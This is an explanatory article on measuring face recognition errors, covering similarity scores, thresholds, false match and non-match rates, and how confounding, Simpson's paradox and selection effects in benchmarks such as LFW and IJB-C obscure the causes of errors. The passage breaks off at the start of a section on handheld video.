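# Finding the causes of face recognition errors when many image conditions vary at once

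## What a face recognition test measures and what varies in its images

Face recognition software judges, from photographs or video, whether two faces belong to the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces use it to search collections of arrest photographs. Deep neural networks trained on millions of faces have dominated the field since about 2015 and have made errors much rarer. The remaining errors are hard to explain. A photograph that the software fails to match may be dark, blurred and turned to one side, and may show the person ten years older than in the photograph on file. The failure alone doesn't show which of these conditions caused it, so finding the cause requires separating the effects of conditions that usually occur together.

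A face recognition test counts comparisons, each between two images. A *matcher* is the algorithm that compares the images and returns a similarity score. Verification (1:1) checks one claimed identity, which takes a single comparison. Identification (1:N) searches a database of N people, which in many systems takes N comparisons.

### From two photographs to a decision

When a traveller stands at an automatic border gate, the system puts the passport photograph and a new picture from the gate's camera through the same steps. A detector finds the face in each picture. Another program locates landmarks such as the eyes and the mouth, and an alignment step rotates, scales and shifts the face until the landmarks sit at fixed positions. For example, *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) gave three of its four networks images of 112 × 112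 pixels with the eyes on row 52, at columns 38 and 74. For faces in profile, where only one eye shows, it used that eye and the mouth for alignment.

A neural network then turns each aligned face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often 512 of them, that works like a set of coordinates. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b it is

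s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With only two numbers per face, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The gate opens if the score is at or above a fixed *threshold*.

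A fault early in this chain looks the same in the final result as a failure to recognize the face. Alignment should cancel roll, the tilt of the head towards one shoulder, because roll only rotates the face within the picture. But in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that roll greatly affected the results, and they suspected that alignment programs fail at extreme tilts. They thought earlier studies had probably missed this because people had aligned the faces by hand. de Freitas Pereira and colleagues deliberately used hand-marked landmarks to test recognition rather than landmark detection. Both choices are defensible, but a test with hand-marked landmarks cannot reveal a failure of automatic alignment, so it is worth checking who placed the landmarks when a study reports that roll has no effect.

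### Two kinds of error

Developers choose their own scales for the similarity score, which is not a probability. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A threshold is therefore meaningful only for one matcher, and often only for one version of it.

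To see how a threshold performs, a tester needs pairs with known answers. A *genuine pair* is two images of the same person, and an *impostor pair* is two images of different people. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above it. Older studies mostly write "false accept rate" (FAR) for FMR, and instead of FNMR they report the verification rate, which is 1 − FNMR. (Strictly, the ISO standard reserves "false accept" for transactions that may involve several attempts. Few papers keep to this.)

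Take ten genuine pairs and ten impostor pairs, with these invented scores:

- Genuine: 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.33
- Impostor: 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, −0.02

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
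| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.60 removes all four false matches but adds three false rejections. Plotting the verification rate against the FMR for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which here passes through 100% at an FMR of 40%, 90% at 20%, 80% at 10% and 70% at zero. The closer the curve runs to the top left corner, the better the matcher. A single error rate describes only one point on the curve, so an FNMR means very little without its FMR, and the choice of threshold can change the apparent result of a comparison between conditions.

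The zero in the last row is weak evidence of a low FMR, because with ten impostor pairs the smallest FMR above zero that a test can show is 10%. Border and security systems run at rates like one in 100,000 or one in a million, and measuring those takes millions of impostor pairs. NIST's slides also recommend pairing impostors of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. Telling an old man from a young woman is easy, so a test full of such pairs would make the matcher seem more accurate than it is.

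### The factors, and why they belong to pairs

A *factor*, which many papers call a "covariate", is any property of the person, the image or the setting that may affect the score. A person's sex and skin tone stay the same from one image to the next, as does age over a short enough period. Expression, glasses, hairstyle and the direction of the head can change between images. Image factors include blur, resolution and compression, which discards detail to make the file smaller. Setting factors include the lighting and whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors.

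These groups are useful, but they overlap. The label "outdoors" covers several conditions at once, and Lu and colleagues connect it with illumination, resolution and blur. Poor photography can also cause errors that depend on a property of the person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes two ways this happens: exposure that is too low for dark skin or too high for fair skin, and a camera that nobody has adjusted for a very tall or very short person, whose face then appears at a pitch angle, tilted up or down. In that second case, a high FNMR for tall people would be due to the camera's position.

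A visibly poor image does not always prevent a correct match. Some systems give each photograph a quality score meant to predict whether it will be good enough for recognition. Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

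False non-matches depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST, whereas false matches arise mainly because two faces are anatomically alike, and they occur even in pristine photographs. Blur is therefore a much better first guess when a genuine pair fails to match than when an impostor pair matches.

A matcher scores pairs of images, so how difficult a pose is depends on both images. Pose has three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch and roll. Suppose a man has turned 60 degrees to his left in one photograph. If the other image is a passport portrait, the matcher must compare two largely different views of his head. If he has turned 60 degrees to his left in the other image too, the views are similar and the comparison is easier. An analyst therefore needs the angles in each image as well as the difference between them.

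Glasses work in a similar way. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which wearing them consistently may have helped verification outdoors, although occluding the eyes generally hurts it. They also separate the question of whether some age groups are harder to recognize than others from the effect of ageing. Ageing is the time between the two photographs, so it is a property of the pair. They cite a study of police photographs in which genuine scores fell significantly as this gap grew, yet on average genuine pairs stayed recognizable at an FMR of 0.01% for gaps of up to 15 years. In impostor pairs, even sex and skin tone are properties of the pair, because the two people may differ in them.

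### From posed photographs to the web

Researchers first dealt with all this variation by controlling most of it. Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection, contains some 755,000 images of 337 people, taken from 15 viewpoints, under 19 lighting conditions and with 7 expressions. Such sets make it easy to compare conditions, but they include few people (the earlier CMU PIE has 41,368 images of only 68 people), and Lu and colleagues objected that results from constrained photography apply less well in practice. By 2007, according to de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, software had already overtaken people at recognizing faces under controlled conditions, so testing on more studio portraits was becoming less informative.

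Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) appeared the same year. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, according to *A survey of facial recognition techniques* (Bahjat, 2025). The images are news photographs from the web, so lighting, expression, age and background vary much as they do in the press. This makes LFW an *unconstrained benchmark*, a test set of images taken for purposes other than testing. Strong side views are scarce because the faces were found with an automatic detector that worked best on faces turned towards the camera. The standard test also has only 3,000 impostor pairs, too few to measure an FMR below about 0.03%.

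The Janus benchmarks, which grew out of a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, went further on both counts. IJB-B (2017) has 1,845 people in 21,798 still images and 7,011 videos. Its extension, IJB-C (2018), has 3,531 people in 31,334 images and 11,779 videos, and was designed to include variety in occlusion, occupation and geographic origin. It also comes with a test protocol that labels seven factors, among them pose, age, skin tone and whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. Tests on these sets often compare two *templates*. A template is a group of images of one person that the software merges, for instance by averaging their embeddings, so it can contain several poses and kinds of light.

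Unconstrained images made the tests more realistic. Lu and colleagues found their result on roll in such images, using automatic alignment, and hand-aligned portraits would have concealed it. Their data also let them study people over 65, when most of the subjects in earlier work had been under 40, and measure error at FMRs of one in 100,000 and below. But as de Freitas Pereira and colleagues complain, unconstrained sets mix the factors, so it is no longer clear which one caused an error.

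### How accurate leading matchers are now

The main public benchmark is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), called FRVT in older papers. Developers submit matchers, and NIST runs them on photographs from visa applications, border crossings and arrests. These images are less controlled than studio portraits but more controlled than photographs from the web. The visa-style photographs are taken with a dedicated camera and an attendant present, and subjects hold a uniform pose without glasses. The border photographs vary more in pose, cropping and exposure.

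By March 2026 the 1:1 test covered more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. This means it rejected about one genuine pair in 93 when its threshold was set to accept one impostor pair in a million.

The leading algorithms do better. In August 2020, the best FNMRs at that same FMR were already between 0.0025 and 0.0035 on visa photographs and mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Six years later, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described the top algorithms as converging in accuracy on the mature benchmarks, with competition moving to difficult capture conditions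 and demographic differences. On good frontal photographs, a leading matcher in late 2026 fails to match at most a few genuine pairs in a thousand.

Search accuracy has improved too. NIST reported in 2018 that 0.2% of searches failed, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. Test results from the early 2010s describe software that should no longer be in use. In March 2025 the eleventh-best algorithm in one category put the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared a low-quality webcam picture with 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. That figure involves no threshold, so it cannot be compared with an FNMR.

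Matchers rank differently on different photographs, so none of these figures alone describes a matcher's accuracy. One FRTE category pairs mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, and another pairs a border photograph with a visa photograph at a yaw of 45 degrees or more. In the March 2026 results, a new algorithm from the company ROC came fourth on the mugshots and fourteenth on the turned faces. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* gives figures from the developer Paravision, which reported that its 2025 software cut errors by 6.9% when comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs and by 66.6% in searches with full profile views. The first is a 1:1 result and the second a 1:N result, so they are not strictly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that most of the room for improvement was in pose.

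Low error rates also leave fewer failures to study. At an FNMR of 0.3%, ten thousand genuine pairs yield about thirty failures, which an analyst has to divide among every combination of pose, light, blur and age in the set.

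## Why a mixed benchmark cannot show what caused its errors

When a matcher rejects a genuine pair from LFW or IJB-C, the two photographs usually differ in several ways at once, and the test records only the rejection. In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) argued that in most research, developers tested their networks on sets with "various sources of image variability present at once", which made it hard to draw clear conclusions about where the errors came from. They therefore degraded photographs by computer, one property at a time.

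Five years later, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues described how this holds back research. Surveys of the field reported impressive scores on LFW and IJB-C, but nobody could tell from those scores which difficulties software had overcome and which still needed work. In their own experiments, the team mostly used older datasets that vary the conditions separately.

A larger benchmark with the same mixture would not help, for reasons that are easiest to see with invented numbers.

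### An effect of pose that does not exist

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 genuine pairs, 5,000 frontal and 5,000 profile. Most of the frontal pairs are sharp and most of the profile pairs are blurred, perhaps because the profile pictures show people walking past a camera. Suppose also that blur alone affects the matcher, which rejects 2% of sharp pairs and 20% of blurred pairs in either pose.

| Rejected pairs | Sharp | Blurred | All |
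|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 90 of 4,500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 190 of 5,000 (3.8%) |
| Profile | 10 of 500 (2%) | 900 of 4,500 (20%) | 910 of 5,000 (18.2%) |
| All | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 1,100 of 10,000 (11%) |

Pose has no effect on the errors here, but an analyst who has labels for pose and none for blur sees only the right-hand column, where profile pairs fail almost five times as often as frontal pairs. That correctly describes this benchmark, but a developer who responded by training the network on thousands of sharp profile faces would not be addressing the cause of the errors.

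This is *confounding*, in which a factor seems to have an effect, or none, because another cause of error varies along with it. Papers on face recognition often use the word more loosely. *Understanding Confounding Factors in Face Detection and Recognition* (Otto, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses "confounding factors" for conditions that can make recognition worse, and lists pose, illumination, expression, facial hair and resolution. In the statistical sense, blur confounds pose in the table only because blur and profile views occur together. If half the pairs in each pose were blurred, blur would do just as much damage, but both poses would have an FNMR of 11%, so pose would not seem to affect the error rate.

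The two small cells are what makes the table solvable. If pose were the real cause, the 500 sharp profile pairs should yield about 100 failures, and they yield 10. Now remove both small cells, so that every frontal pair is sharp and every profile pair is blurred. Write the FNMR, in percent, as

FNMR = a + b × (1 if profile) + c × (1 if blurred),

where b is the effect of pose and c the effect of blur. The frontal pairs give a = 2. The profile pairs give a + b + c = 20, so b + c = 18, and that is all the data contain. Blur could account for all 18 points, or pose could, or each could account for nine. A million more pairs of the same two kinds would measure the sum more precisely and still leave its division open. No statistical method can get around this without an assumption from outside the data.

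Cells with very few pairs are almost as bad as empty ones. Suppose the benchmark has ten sharp profile pairs and the matcher accepts all of them. This would happen 82% of the time if only blur mattered (0.98 to the tenth power), and still 11% of the time if only pose mattered. The result is evidence for blur, but too weak to settle the question.

Measuring a good matcher's errors takes much larger cells because it fails so rarely. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of factors, and seven factors with just two levels each make 128 cells. The IJB-C protocol that labels seven factors has 7,819,362 genuine pairs, but they come from only 3,531 people. One person's pairs share a face and a skin tone, and often an occasion and a camera, so a cell with thousands of pairs may contain only a few people.

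### A ranking that reverses

Confounding can also reverse the result of a comparison. In a second invented example, a matcher processes 10,000 genuine pairs from each of two groups of people.

| Rejected pairs | Indoors | Outdoors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 9,000 (3%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 420 of 10,000 (4.2%) |
| Group B | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 840 of 7,000 (12%) | 900 of 10,000 (9.0%) |

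The matcher does worse on group A both indoors and outdoors, yet overall it rejects group B more than twice as often. Each group's overall rate is an average weighted by setting: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2% for A, and 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.0% for B. Group A has the lower overall rate because 90% of its pairs come from the easier indoor setting, compared with 30% of B's. If both groups had half their pairs indoors, the rates would be 9% for A and 7% for B. Statisticians call the reversal in the overall rates *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

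Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 9.0% is how often the system now turns away members of group B. Finding out whether the matcher handles B's faces worse requires comparing the groups within each setting.

Splitting by a condition isn't always right, though, because it removes whatever part of the effect acts through that condition. The tall traveller's face, for example, appears at a pitch angle because nobody adjusted the camera. Comparing tall and short people only at equal pitch angles would hide the real disadvantage that the camera's position causes for tall people.

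The direction of cause can be hard to establish even for familiar factors. Atzori, Fenu and Marras (2022), in *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics*, point out that sex may be the main cause of the difference in error rates between women and men, with facial hair and cosmetics as secondary factors. Alternatively, sex may matter only because men and women differ in how often they have beards or wear make-up, and a table of error rates by sex would look the same in both cases.

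Their results show that a comparison on one attribute can change when the data are split by another. They trained ten networks on photographs balanced by sex and by three ethnic groups, then tested them on 4,804 other people. One of the five networks in their main results rejected 6.7% of genuine pairs for women and 6.5% for men. When they split the pairs by ethnicity, its rejection rate was lower for women than for men among Asian people (5.8% against 6.9%) and Black people (6.4% against 7.1%), but higher for women among Caucasian people (7.8% against 5.5%).

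Atzori and colleagues describe such trends as disappearing or reversing. None of the five networks showed the comparison between women and men reversing in every ethnic group, as a true Simpson's paradox would require. The pattern looks more like an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With roughly 800 people in each subgroup, chance may also explain some of the smaller gaps. Still, anyone who saw only the 6.7% and 6.5% would have concluded that sex made almost no difference to this network.

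Older studies disagree about whether men or women are easier to recognize, as one would expect if each study had its own mixture of conditions. Lu and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2001 to 2008 in which men were easier to recognize in seven results, women were easier in five, and six showed no effect. They also cite work showing that moving from indoor to outdoor photographs could reverse the difference. The studies also used different matchers, so confounding may not fully explain the disagreement.

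### Missing labels and broad labels

Splitting the results by blur resolves the first table only if somebody has recorded which photographs are blurred. The IJB-B and IJB-C protocols label seven factors, but not blur, expression, make-up or compression, so an analyst who relied on those labels could not draw up the first table. Lu and colleagues suggest that software recognizes women less well partly because make-up changes their appearance, but an analyst could not check this with the labels.

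Some factors do not occur to anyone in advance. Few people would think to label the background in a test of face recognition, but when Lu and colleagues looked at impostor pairs with surprisingly high similarity scores, they noticed that the images were very blurred and that the two images in each pair had similar backgrounds.

Labels can also be missing for good reasons. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a proposal for standard documentation of machine learning data, notes that data protection and privacy can prevent the creators of a dataset from obtaining demographic information. If they collected the images from websites, they may have no way to ask the people shown. Software can fill some gaps. Atzori and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft service to estimate make-up, blur, head angles and other attributes for every photograph, but they call it an opaque black box and plan to replace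 it. If such a service tends to mistake dim light for blur, the analysis will attribute errors caused by dim light to blur.

A label such as "outdoors" may also cover several conditions, each of which may need a different remedy: a lamp for poor light, a camera with more pixels for low resolution, or a shorter exposure for blur. In most studies, recognition is better indoors. But in research that Lu and colleagues cite, recognition was often better outdoors for high-resolution images and better indoors for low-resolution ones. A single estimate of the effect of being outdoors would therefore depend on which cameras the photographers used.

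Labels can even be based on the errors they are meant to explain. The Good, the Bad & the Ugly, a well-known collection of frontal photographs, has three levels of difficulty, which Lu and colleagues say reflect how well software verified the faces. According to de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, the levels mainly test different illumination. They may differ in illumination, but if the pairs were sorted by error, the "ugly" group contains pairs that were hard for any reason, so its high error rate is not evidence about the effect of lighting.

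### How photographs get into a benchmark

The mixture of conditions in a benchmark depends on how people collected the photographs, and their method can itself create confounding.

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built LFW, the dataset described in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by running the Viola-Jones face detector on news photographs that researchers at Berkeley had gathered from the web. They then removed by hand detections that were not faces, people they could not name from general knowledge or the caption, and duplicate pictures.

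Each step in collecting LFW changed the mix of image conditions. The face detector kept out most side views and let through few faces seen from above or below, and the news photographs included little extreme or very dim lighting. Fame also affected who could appear in genuine pairs. Of the 5,749 people in LFW, 4,069 appear in only one photograph, so all the genuine pairs come from the other 1,680, whom the press had photographed more than once.

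Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* that such filtering had made the field look better than it was. Matchers at the time verified about 99% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%, but only for faces that an ordinary detector could find. Their accuracy on other faces was unknown, and they did poorly on surveillance video.

Filtering can leave out hard cases and also create a correlation between image conditions. A face detector may still find a blurred face if it is frontal, and a profile face if it is sharp, but miss most faces that are both blurred and in profile. In the photographs that remain, profile faces will be sharper on average than frontal ones, even if pose and blur were unrelated before filtering.

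Suppose 1,000 genuine pairs of each kind go through such a filter, and this time pose raises the FNMR by six percentage points.

| Kind of pair | True FNMR | Pairs left after filtering | Rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, sharp | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Frontal, blurred | 20% | 800 | 160 |
| Profile, sharp | 8% | 400 | 32 |
| Profile, blurred | 26% | 50 | 13 |

The benchmark now shows 180 failures in 1,800 frontal pairs and 45 in 450 profile pairs, an FNMR of 10% for both. Without the detector's filtering, the figures would have been 11% and 17%. Removing the blurred profile faces has hidden a real effect of pose. Statisticians call this distortion *Berkson's paradox* or collider bias. An analyst with accurate blur labels could still recover the six-point difference by comparing only sharp pairs. Without those labels, the data look like good evidence that pose does not increase errors.

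Klare and colleagues built IJB-A, the predecessor of IJB-B and IJB-C, without using a face detector to find the faces. They chose 500 people by name from across the world and paid at least five online workers per image to draw boxes around the faces. Drawing the boxes by hand brought in the full range of poses. But they still found the pictures by searching the internet for material with a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it. The people had to be prominent enough that others had published pictures and videos of them under that licence, and the search engine had to match each picture to the right name. Such pictures probably differ from security camera frames in many ways at once.

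### Looking through the failures

An obvious shortcut is to look at the failed pairs. Paplhám and Franc (2025) offer a recent example in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*. Their software estimates the year of a photograph by recognizing the people in it, judging how old each one looks and adding that age to the person's year of birth. They tested it on stills from films and television, examined the cases with the largest dating errors and found that most began with a wrong identification. They wrote that the misidentifications were typically caused by masks, glasses, heavy make-up, extreme expressions, profile views and long-distance shots.

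All of these are plausible, and other research supports several of them. But the analysis does not count how often the same conditions occur in photographs the software identified correctly. Make-up and strong expressions are common in film stills, so they probably appear in many of the correctly identified photographs too.

The same set of failures can support opposite conclusions, depending on how common a condition is in the whole benchmark. Suppose 40 of 100 failed photographs show glasses. If 10% of all the photographs show glasses, faces with glasses fail six times as often as faces without. If 40% do, the two groups fail equally often. If 60% do, faces with glasses fail less than half as often as faces without.

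Counting the successes as well as the errors helps, but it does not remove confounding. In the first table of this section, 83% of the rejected pairs are profile pairs, compared with 46% of the accepted pairs. An inspector who compared these figures would still wrongly blame pose.

The choice of failures also matters. Paplhám and Franc looked at the largest dating errors, which favour confusions between people of different generations, because confusing two actors born in the same year hardly changes the date. The software that named the faces also filtered them. It compared each face with portraits of the people listed for that still and rejected any match with a cosine similarity below 0.2. A face disguised well enough to fall below that limit received no name and could not appear among the known failures. The loss is probably small, since a manual check of 1,000 faces found only three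 missing matches and no wrong ones, but the missing faces are likely to be among the hardest.

Inspecting errors is a good way to find hypotheses, but those hypotheses then need testing. After noticing the blurred impostor pairs with similar backgrounds, Lu and colleagues multiplied the similarity score by a number below 1 whenever the face detector had little confidence in one of the two images. Lowering this multiplier from 0.95 to 0.80 raised the share of genuine pairs that one of their networks verified on IJB-B from 41.0% to 47.2%, at an FMR of one in 100,000. Poor images were evidently causing some of the high impostor scores. The change could not show whether the blur or the background was responsible, because it lowered the scores of all low-confidence pairs alike.

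### What a mixed benchmark can answer

A reasonable defense of these benchmarks is that nobody built them to explain errors. Huang and colleagues built LFW to learn how well software copes with photographs that people had taken for other purposes. A laboratory could imitate that variety, but it would have to decide how many people should wear sunglasses, smile, or stand in front of a car or a basketball court. They preferred to use the mixture already present in news photographs, while accepting that these photographs have their own biases and that no single mixture suits every application. They saw LFW as a complement to controlled collections.

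Mixing image conditions is an advantage when measuring a matcher's overall error rate. An FNMR of 11% on a mixed benchmark is a sound estimate of how often the matcher will reject genuine pairs drawn from the same kind of images. The benchmark also allows a fair comparison of two matchers, since both are tested on the same pairs. A buyer whose images closely resemble the benchmark may not need to know what caused the errors.

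Mistaking the cause of the errors leads to wrong predictions when the mix of images changes. Suppose the matcher from the first table is used at a site where 10% of genuine pairs are profile and 80% are blurred. An analyst who believes that pose causes the errors would combine the two pose figures and predict an FNMR of 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 18.2, or 5.2%. Because blur is the actual cause, the true FNMR would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20, or 16.4%.

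## Fixing the threshold before comparing conditions

The invented tables in the previous section give each condition a single FNMR, but FNMR also depends on the threshold. Before comparing conditions, an analyst has to decide whether to use the same threshold for all of them.

The choice of threshold matters because a factor can shift the scores of genuine pairs, impostor pairs, or both. If turning the head lowers both, a threshold chosen for frontal faces is stricter than it needs to be for profile faces. It accepts almost no impostor pairs but rejects many genuine ones.

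### Two error rates for the same profile pairs

Suppose a matcher's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.10. Frontal pairs have a mean score of 0.70 if they are genuine and 0.10 if they are impostors. For profile pairs, the means are 0.50 and 0.00.

A threshold that accepts 0.1% of frontal impostor pairs lies 3.09 standard deviations above their mean, at 0.10 + 0.309 = 0.409. That is only 0.91 standard deviations below the mean of the genuine profile pairs, so the matcher rejects 18% of them. A separate threshold that accepts 0.1% of profile impostor pairs would be 0.00 + 0.309 = 0.309. This is 1.91 standard deviations below the mean of the genuine profile pairs, so the matcher would reject only 2.8% of them.

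| Pairs | Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.409 | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| Profile, same threshold | 0.409 | 18% | 0.002% |
| Profile, own threshold | 0.309 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Both profile figures are correct. The operator of a gate needs the 18%, which is how often a system with one threshold will reject genuine users who appear in profile. The 2.8% is how often the matcher would reject them if the threshold for each pose were set to give the same false match rate. It is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much identity information the network loses when the head turns. Profile pairs are harder by either measure, because the gap between the genuine and impostor means shrinks from 0.60 to 0.50. But most of the 18% arises because both genuine and impostor scores fall while the threshold stays fixed.

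Even when all conditions share one threshold, the measured effect of pose depends on where that threshold is set. At 0.50, the matcher rejects 2.3% of genuine frontal pairs and 50% of genuine profile pairs. At 0.30, it rejects 0.003% of the frontal pairs and 2.3% of the profile pairs. Lowering the threshold shrinks the difference between the two rejection rates from 48 percentage points to about two, but increases the ratio of profile to frontal rejections from 22 to about 700.

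### A separate threshold for each pose

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues used real photographs to demonstrate the problem. They compared Multi-PIE faces at angles from −90 to 90 degrees with frontal portraits, first with one threshold for all angles and then with a separate threshold for each. With separate thresholds, the error rates "drop drastically", though the paper shows this only in a graph.

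They also describe the FMR under the common threshold as close to the intended 0.1% at every angle. It must have differed from 0.1% at some angles, because otherwise the separate thresholds would have equalled the common one and changed nothing. Presumably impostor scores were lower at the difficult angles, which made the FMR lower there too. In the example above, the FMR for profile pairs falls from 0.1% to 0.002%, and both would look like zero on a graph scaled for much larger error rates.

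A benchmark's design can lead researchers to make this mistake. The Celebrities in Frontal-Profile dataset has one test that compares frontal faces with each other and another that compares frontal with profile faces. Researchers usually evaluate the two separately, so each gets its own threshold, whereas a working system applies one threshold to every image. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues acknowledge doing the same in their previous study. The problem is harder to notice in ROC curves. When researchers draw one curve per group, as Lu and colleagues did on IJB-B, reading every curve at an FMR of 0.1% gives each group a different threshold.

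To fix this, they divide the people into a development set and a test set, with nobody in both. They pool the development scores from all conditions, find the single threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1%, and apply it unchanged to the test set. They then report both errors for each condition. Using different people matters because a threshold chosen on the test images partly fits chance features of those images. When the team chose the thresholds directly on the test set, the errors tended to fall further.

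Their development set for pose had 64 people, who form only 2,016 different pairs of people, so a few lookalikes could shift a threshold meant to accept one impostor pair in a thousand. A pooled threshold also depends on the mix of conditions in the pool. If the impostor pairs in the example were half frontal and half profile, the pooled threshold would be 0.389, and the matcher would reject 13% of genuine profile pairs instead of 18%.

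### When separate thresholds are legitimate

A system can use several thresholds if it can identify which condition applies when it compares the images. In *Face Recognition*, Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020) recommended separate thresholds for demographic groups. They tested a network on 800 people, 100 from each of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. With one threshold, the FMR in some groups was about double the intended rate. Separate thresholds brought every group close to the target. Their main test assumed that the ethnicity of the person in one of the images was known, but they report similar results when software estimated it. The same approach would work for pose. Per-pose error rates would describe the performance of a gate that estimates head angle and adjusts its threshold, as long as the test included the angle estimator's mistakes.

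Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) found in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that image quality is harder to handle this way. They searched mugshot databases for 2,123 men, using photographs reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and then enlarged. A threshold of 0.495, set on the original photographs, accepted a match in only 0.6% to 1.7% of searches for men who were in the database. Thresholds tuned to the degraded images, at 0.30 to 0.33, raised this to between 63% and 72%. Operators could not do this tuning in practice, because they would need to know the score distributions for images they had not yet received.

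Much of that improvement also came with more false matches. Pangelinan and colleagues set each threshold to make the two kinds of error equally common, so the low thresholds also accepted a match in 28% to 38% of searches for men who were not in the database, while the fixed threshold accepted almost none. The jump from about 1% to about 65% therefore combines an adjustment for lower scores with a much greater tolerance of false matches. Isolating the adjustment would have required separate thresholds that kept the false match rate constant, as in the pose example.

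### Factors that move impostor scores

For some factors, the choice between a common threshold and separate ones for each condition hardly matters. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred the photographs they searched with but not the database images. For three matchers, genuine scores fell as the blur increased, while impostor scores barely changed. When impostor scores are this stable, a separate threshold with the same FMR is almost the same as the common one.

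That result applies to pairs with one poor image. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) reports that in IJB-A, the impostor pairs with the highest scores all consisted of two low-quality images, while the genuine pairs with the lowest scores mostly combined a good image with a bad one. An analyst who measures the effect of blurring one image therefore cannot assume that the FMR will stay the same when both are blurred.

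Reporting only the FNMR can be misleading, as tests with face masks show. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) digitally added masks to photographs and tested 152 algorithms. At an FMR of one in 100,000, masking one of the two images raised the FNMR of the most accurate algorithms from about 0.3% to about 5% for the largest masks. At a fixed threshold, masking one image usually lowered the FMR slightly. When both images were masked, many algorithms rejected fewer genuine pairs than with one mask, but for most algorithms false matches became 10 to 100 times as common, probably because the masks make different people look alike. An airport that photographed travellers in their masks at check-in, so that later pictures would match, might therefore reject fewer genuine travellers but accept more impostors. Two of the algorithms kept a nearly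 constant FMR in every combination, so developers can avoid the problem.

Reporting only the FMR can mislead in the opposite direction. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) sorted pairs of police-style photographs by the brightness of the facial skin and applied one threshold to all pairs. For African-American men, the neural network tested accepted 0.0374% of impostor pairs when both faces had medium brightness, and 0.0168% when one face was underexposed and the other overexposed. But the mismatched lighting lowered the genuine scores even more than the impostor scores, so the FNMR rose, which the lower FMR alone would not show. Pairs in which both faces were strongly underexposed did worse on both errors, with an FMR of 0.0462% and lower genuine scores.

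### Environments in handheld video

In *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution* (2015), NIST researcher Phillips, with Yates and two other coauthors, looked for the same trade-off in less controlled material. They used the handheld part of the Point and Shoot Face Recognition Challenge, with 1,401 videos of 265 people. A University of Notre Dame team filmed these people over seven weeks in 2011 as they did things such as swinging a golf club under a canopy, writing on an easel in a laboratory or blowing bubbles on a sunny lawn.

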